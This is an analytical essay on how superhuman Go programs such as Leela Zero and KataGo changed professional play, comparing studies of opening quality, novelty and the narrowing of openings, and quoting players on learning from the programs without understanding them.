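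An average can also obscure the first players to change. Players were already using the early 3-3 invasion in tournaments in spring 2017, when the monthly figures had barely changed. In one position, the program Elf rated an ordinary approach 11.5 percentage points worse than the invasion. A player makes 25 of the first 50 moves, so correcting one such error improves the player's average for that game by about 0.46 percentage points. If one game in ten contained the correction, the overall average would improve by less than 0.05 percentage points, too little for this method to detect. The study shows that most professionals did not play better openings soon after the match, but a few leading players could have changed their minds by then.

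### An earlier date

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a US National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, dates the change to February 2017. That month Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who later developed Leela Zero, updated an earlier program, Leela, with the deep-learning methods AlphaGo used. The paper describes the updated Leela as the first publicly available program at least as strong as the best humans. Pascutto wanted to learn how deep learning worked and had no interest in playing Go, so the timing of the update did not depend on what professionals were doing.

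The researchers used Leela Zero to judge the first 30 moves of 25,033 games played from 2015 to 2019 by 1,242 professionals from several countries. Before the update, a player's moves lowered their estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points each, compared with the program's choices. After it, this average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a fall of about 30 percent. Players also made fewer errors of ten percentage points or more, and their worst mistake in a game was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller.

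Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 percentage points more per move than older players. Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 more than Japanese players, whom the researchers chose as a comparison because Japan had shown less interest in Go programs. As evidence of the difference in interest, they cite the AlphaGo matches, which took place in South Korea and China, and the number of searches for "AlphaGo". These are reasonable measures of interest, but the comparison cannot separate AlphaGo's influence from Leela's, because the countries that paid more attention to one also paid more attention to the other.

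The two dates are easier to reconcile than they look. The figure of 0.756 compares the average of everything after February 2017 with the average of everything before. Suppose that nothing changed until the end of October 2017 and that the gap then fell all at once by some amount *d*. The period after February has 34 months, of which 26 come after October, so the comparison would show a fall of

$$\frac{26}{34}\,d \approx 0.76\,d$$

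A sudden fall of about one percentage point in October would therefore produce the same 0.756. The researchers' other results suggest the improvement was gradual. Before the update, the gap was closing by 0.007 percentage points a quarter, and afterwards it closed 0.116 percentage points a quarter faster. Younger players' advantage became large and lasting about four quarters after the update, in early 2018, when Leela Zero was already available.

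The dates don't separate the effects of Leela and Leela Zero from those of DeepMind's own publications, because each program's release came soon after one. Master finished its sixty wins about a month before the Leela update. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero a week before Leela Zero appeared, and AlphaGo Teach, which gave win rates for thousands of openings, seven weeks after Leela Zero. A professional who improved in the winter of 2017 could have learned from any of these. The studies do rule out a large, immediate improvement in most professionals' openings after the match with Lee.

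Both research teams used Leela Zero to evaluate play, and Choi and colleagues say the South Korean national team was training with it. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from players imitating Leela Zero, including its mistakes. A later study used a different program for its evaluations.

### New moves before and after 2016

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to judge the first 60 moves of each professional game in a collection covering 1950 to 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. KataGo examined 10,000 continuations for each move. By its estimate, the quality of human openings changed little from 1950 to 2016, although opening theory went through several fashions. Quality then rose steeply.

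The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the collection. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so earlier moves scored higher, with move 10 scoring 50. Scores had fallen gradually for decades because each year's games added to the sequences already on record. After 2016–17 they jumped because players were departing from recorded sequences earlier.

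They then compared the quality of these new moves with all the others, allowing for the player and the move's place in the game. Their estimates follow, in percentage points of win rate relative to familiar moves from before the strong programs.

| | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before the programs, new moves were usually worse than familiar ones. Afterwards they were almost as good, on average only about a tenth of a percentage point worse. The paper's title suggests that novelty caused the improvement, but the researchers leave that open, and familiar moves also improved a good deal. The study treats 2016–17 as a single event, so it cannot settle the argument over dates.

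The researchers tested whether players had improved by memorising the program's moves. They set aside the 40 percent or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the rest had also improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although 99 percent of games were already new by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice, and a player who had memorised a single line would not know those replies.

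These tests make it unlikely that players memorized whole openings, but they are less convincing evidence against memorizing smaller pieces. A game can be new as a whole even when both players have memorized the sequence in its lower left corner. Players can also use a program at home to look up answers to an opponent's second-best and third-best moves. A move that differs from KataGo's choice may be Leela Zero's choice, or one that KataGo rates almost as highly.

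### Fewer openings

Professionals were leaving the old openings earlier, while their corner play was becoming more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in each quarter of the board. Until 2017, the four most common of these patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of each year's total. Their share then rose as high as 37 percent. The most popular pattern of the later period had almost never been played before and soon reached 18.7 percent.

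The researchers also used a measure of concentration that economists apply to markets. It adds up the squares of the shares *s<sub>i</sub>* of all the patterns:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If *n* patterns were equally common, *H* would be 1/*n*. *H* rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so the variety in professional corner play fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

The two findings are consistent because they measure different things. A game counts as new if its sequence of moves over the whole board has not occurred before. When professionals dropped the old corner patterns for a few that nobody used to play, their games diverged from earlier recorded games sooner, which could happen even if they were all playing the same new patterns.

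The strongest players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, and 52.6 percent of those started by players in the bottom tenth. The researchers think strong players are better able to understand a program's suggestions without an explanation. Strong players may also have more time to study, and more to lose if an opponent knows the best line and they do not.

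Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on later parts of the game, where preparation runs out. 세계일보's March 2026 article *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* quotes a similar view from an official of the Korea Baduk Association, South Korea's professional Go body. The official thought that fights in the centre had become more common because players cannot follow the program's line all the way, and that fighting often starts where they depart from it.

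Ke Jie readily copied AlphaGo's openings in 2017, but by 2021 he was tired of them. He told a Chinese news outlet that watching the same opening moves over and over was "very tiring and painful". *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reproduces the article containing this quotation, which Michelle Kim wrote for MIT Technology Review in February 2026.

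### What a better opening is worth

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks that small gains in the opening matter little between humans, and a rough calculation supports him. In the games that Choi and colleagues studied in 2021, each player made 15 of the first 30 moves and gained about 0.756 percentage points of win rate on each, or 11 altogether. Shin, Kim and Kim found an average loss of 3.5 percentage points a move over games of 216 moves, so each player lost about 380 points per game. (The total can exceed 100 because the opponent's mistakes raise the player's win rate again.) The better opening therefore reduces a player's losses by about 3 percent, and an opponent who has studied the same program benefits as much.

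In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who trains with programs, argues that the 2023 data show a minimal effect on human performance and disputes the claim that experts now play better. That seems too strong for the opening, where the improvement is clear and follows 66 years in which KataGo analysis found hardly any. It is more plausible for the game as a whole, because the 2020 study found no visible change in the middle game, where professionals' moves lose the most.

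Opening knowledge can still decide games when one player has it and the other does not. After the Leela update, the chance of winning for players under 28 rose by about 3 percentage points relative to older players. Their extra gain in the opening was 0.21 percentage points a move over 15 moves, which also comes to about 3. The two figures agree partly by luck, since younger players also gained a little in later moves, and teenagers would have been getting stronger with age anyway. But the agreement suggests that older players lost games because their knowledge was out of date. Wu is probably right, though, about choices between two openings that KataGo rates half a percentage point apart.

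If so, the quality of the moves cannot fully explain why professionals converged on so few openings, since many others are almost as good. Professionals also have good reason to play a familiar line because it saves time on the clock and lowers the risk of facing moves the opponent has prepared.

### Playing the program's move and accepting it

A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, reported in the MIT Technology Review article, found that players' moves matched the program's choice 28.5 percent of the time on average. Shin Jinseo, whom fans call "Shintelligence", matched it 37.5 percent of the time. In a game of 216 moves, where each player makes 108, the average player would match the program about 31 times and Shin about 40 times.

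Professionals can match a program's moves without copying it, because good players and good programs often find the same move. Shin, Kim and colleagues' 40 percent came from opening moves going back to 1950, and for 66 of those 71 years there was no strong program to copy. The 28.5 percent average may not be high, because the article gives no figure for professionals before 2016, and a different program or stage of the game would change it.

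Direct copying shows more clearly in the size of the gap. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online tournament game against a leading player, and confessed two months later. Shin, Kim and Kim found that the teenager's average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 percentage points in that game, compared with 2.35 in 51 others. This is only one case, but it was a useful check on the measure because the researchers knew the cheating had happened.

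Professionals learn the programs' moves at home, and many say they cannot explain them. Kim Chae-young, one of the best female players in the world, told MIT Technology Review that she had needed time to abandon everything she had learned before. She studies by following the suggestions of KataGo, which gives win rates but no reasons. She describes this as developing "a gut feeling, an intuition" more than thinking through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says top players can reproduce the programs' moves but have not yet worked out the general principles behind them.

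This makes "reasoning" an awkward word for what Leela Zero gave professionals in 2017, although Shin, Kim and Kim use it. Players could see what the program predicted would follow each move and how it rated the result. They had to work out the reasons themselves, and for many moves they still haven't, but the predictions and ratings were enough to improve their openings.

In a 2021 interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jinseo said that reviewing a game with colleagues to find the mistakes had become almost meaningless. If the win rate falls from 60 to 40 percent after a move, the move was an error. According to 세계일보, the Sosohoe, a long-standing study group of South Korean professionals, has lost much of its purpose for the same reason. Players now settle arguments by consulting KataGo instead of deferring to the strongest player present, and a player who plays its move may be accepting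 only that KataGo is stronger.

Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, says that he learned Go as an art and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". He used to enjoy showing fans a new way to play, and he says that his reason for playing has vanished. His complaint applies even when the copied moves are good, because a player can win more games with them while contributing nothing of their own.

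Ryu Dong-wan, a 4-dan who trains about 30 young players hoping to turn professional, says in 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* that a program gives the answer so easily that children may stop thinking for themselves. He wants them to understand why a move is good instead of memorising it, because otherwise they may be able to solve only problems they already know. One of his students, a 17-year-old who has studied Go for 14 years, calls the programs a source of model answers but thinks people cannot fully understand them.

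There are also reasons to think that players gained some understanding. Their moves improved even where they could hardly have memorised them, and Shin Jinseo regularly disagrees with KataGo in his commentaries, which someone who only copied it would have no reason to do. He told MIT Technology Review that he constantly thinks about why the program chose a move. Kim Taehoon, a professor at Sogang University, told 세계일보 that players broaden their own thinking by trying to understand moves they would not have found by intuition. The top male players had seemed invincible to Kim Chae-young, but when she analysed their games with KataGo, she found that they made mistakes.

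Nicholas Tomlin, a computer scientist who has looked for Go concepts inside AlphaGo Zero, thinks players have picked up "probably only a small portion" of what they could learn from the programs. In 2024 DeepMind researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and taught them to grandmasters with puzzles. Nobody has yet done the same with professional Go players.

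Lee can think that the game has lost what he valued in it and still believe that players have become much stronger. In *8 years later*, written for Google's blog, Lee (2024) says that Go players have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that Go had shown how quickly people's abilities rise as they understand and learn from AI. He compared the gap in strength between himself and Shin Jinseo to that between heaven and earth.

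At an event for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, Shin Jinseo said that everyone now studies with programs, which look only for the winning answer, and that players should also think about why they play. He said he used to care only about winning or losing, and now wants to play Go that he can explain.
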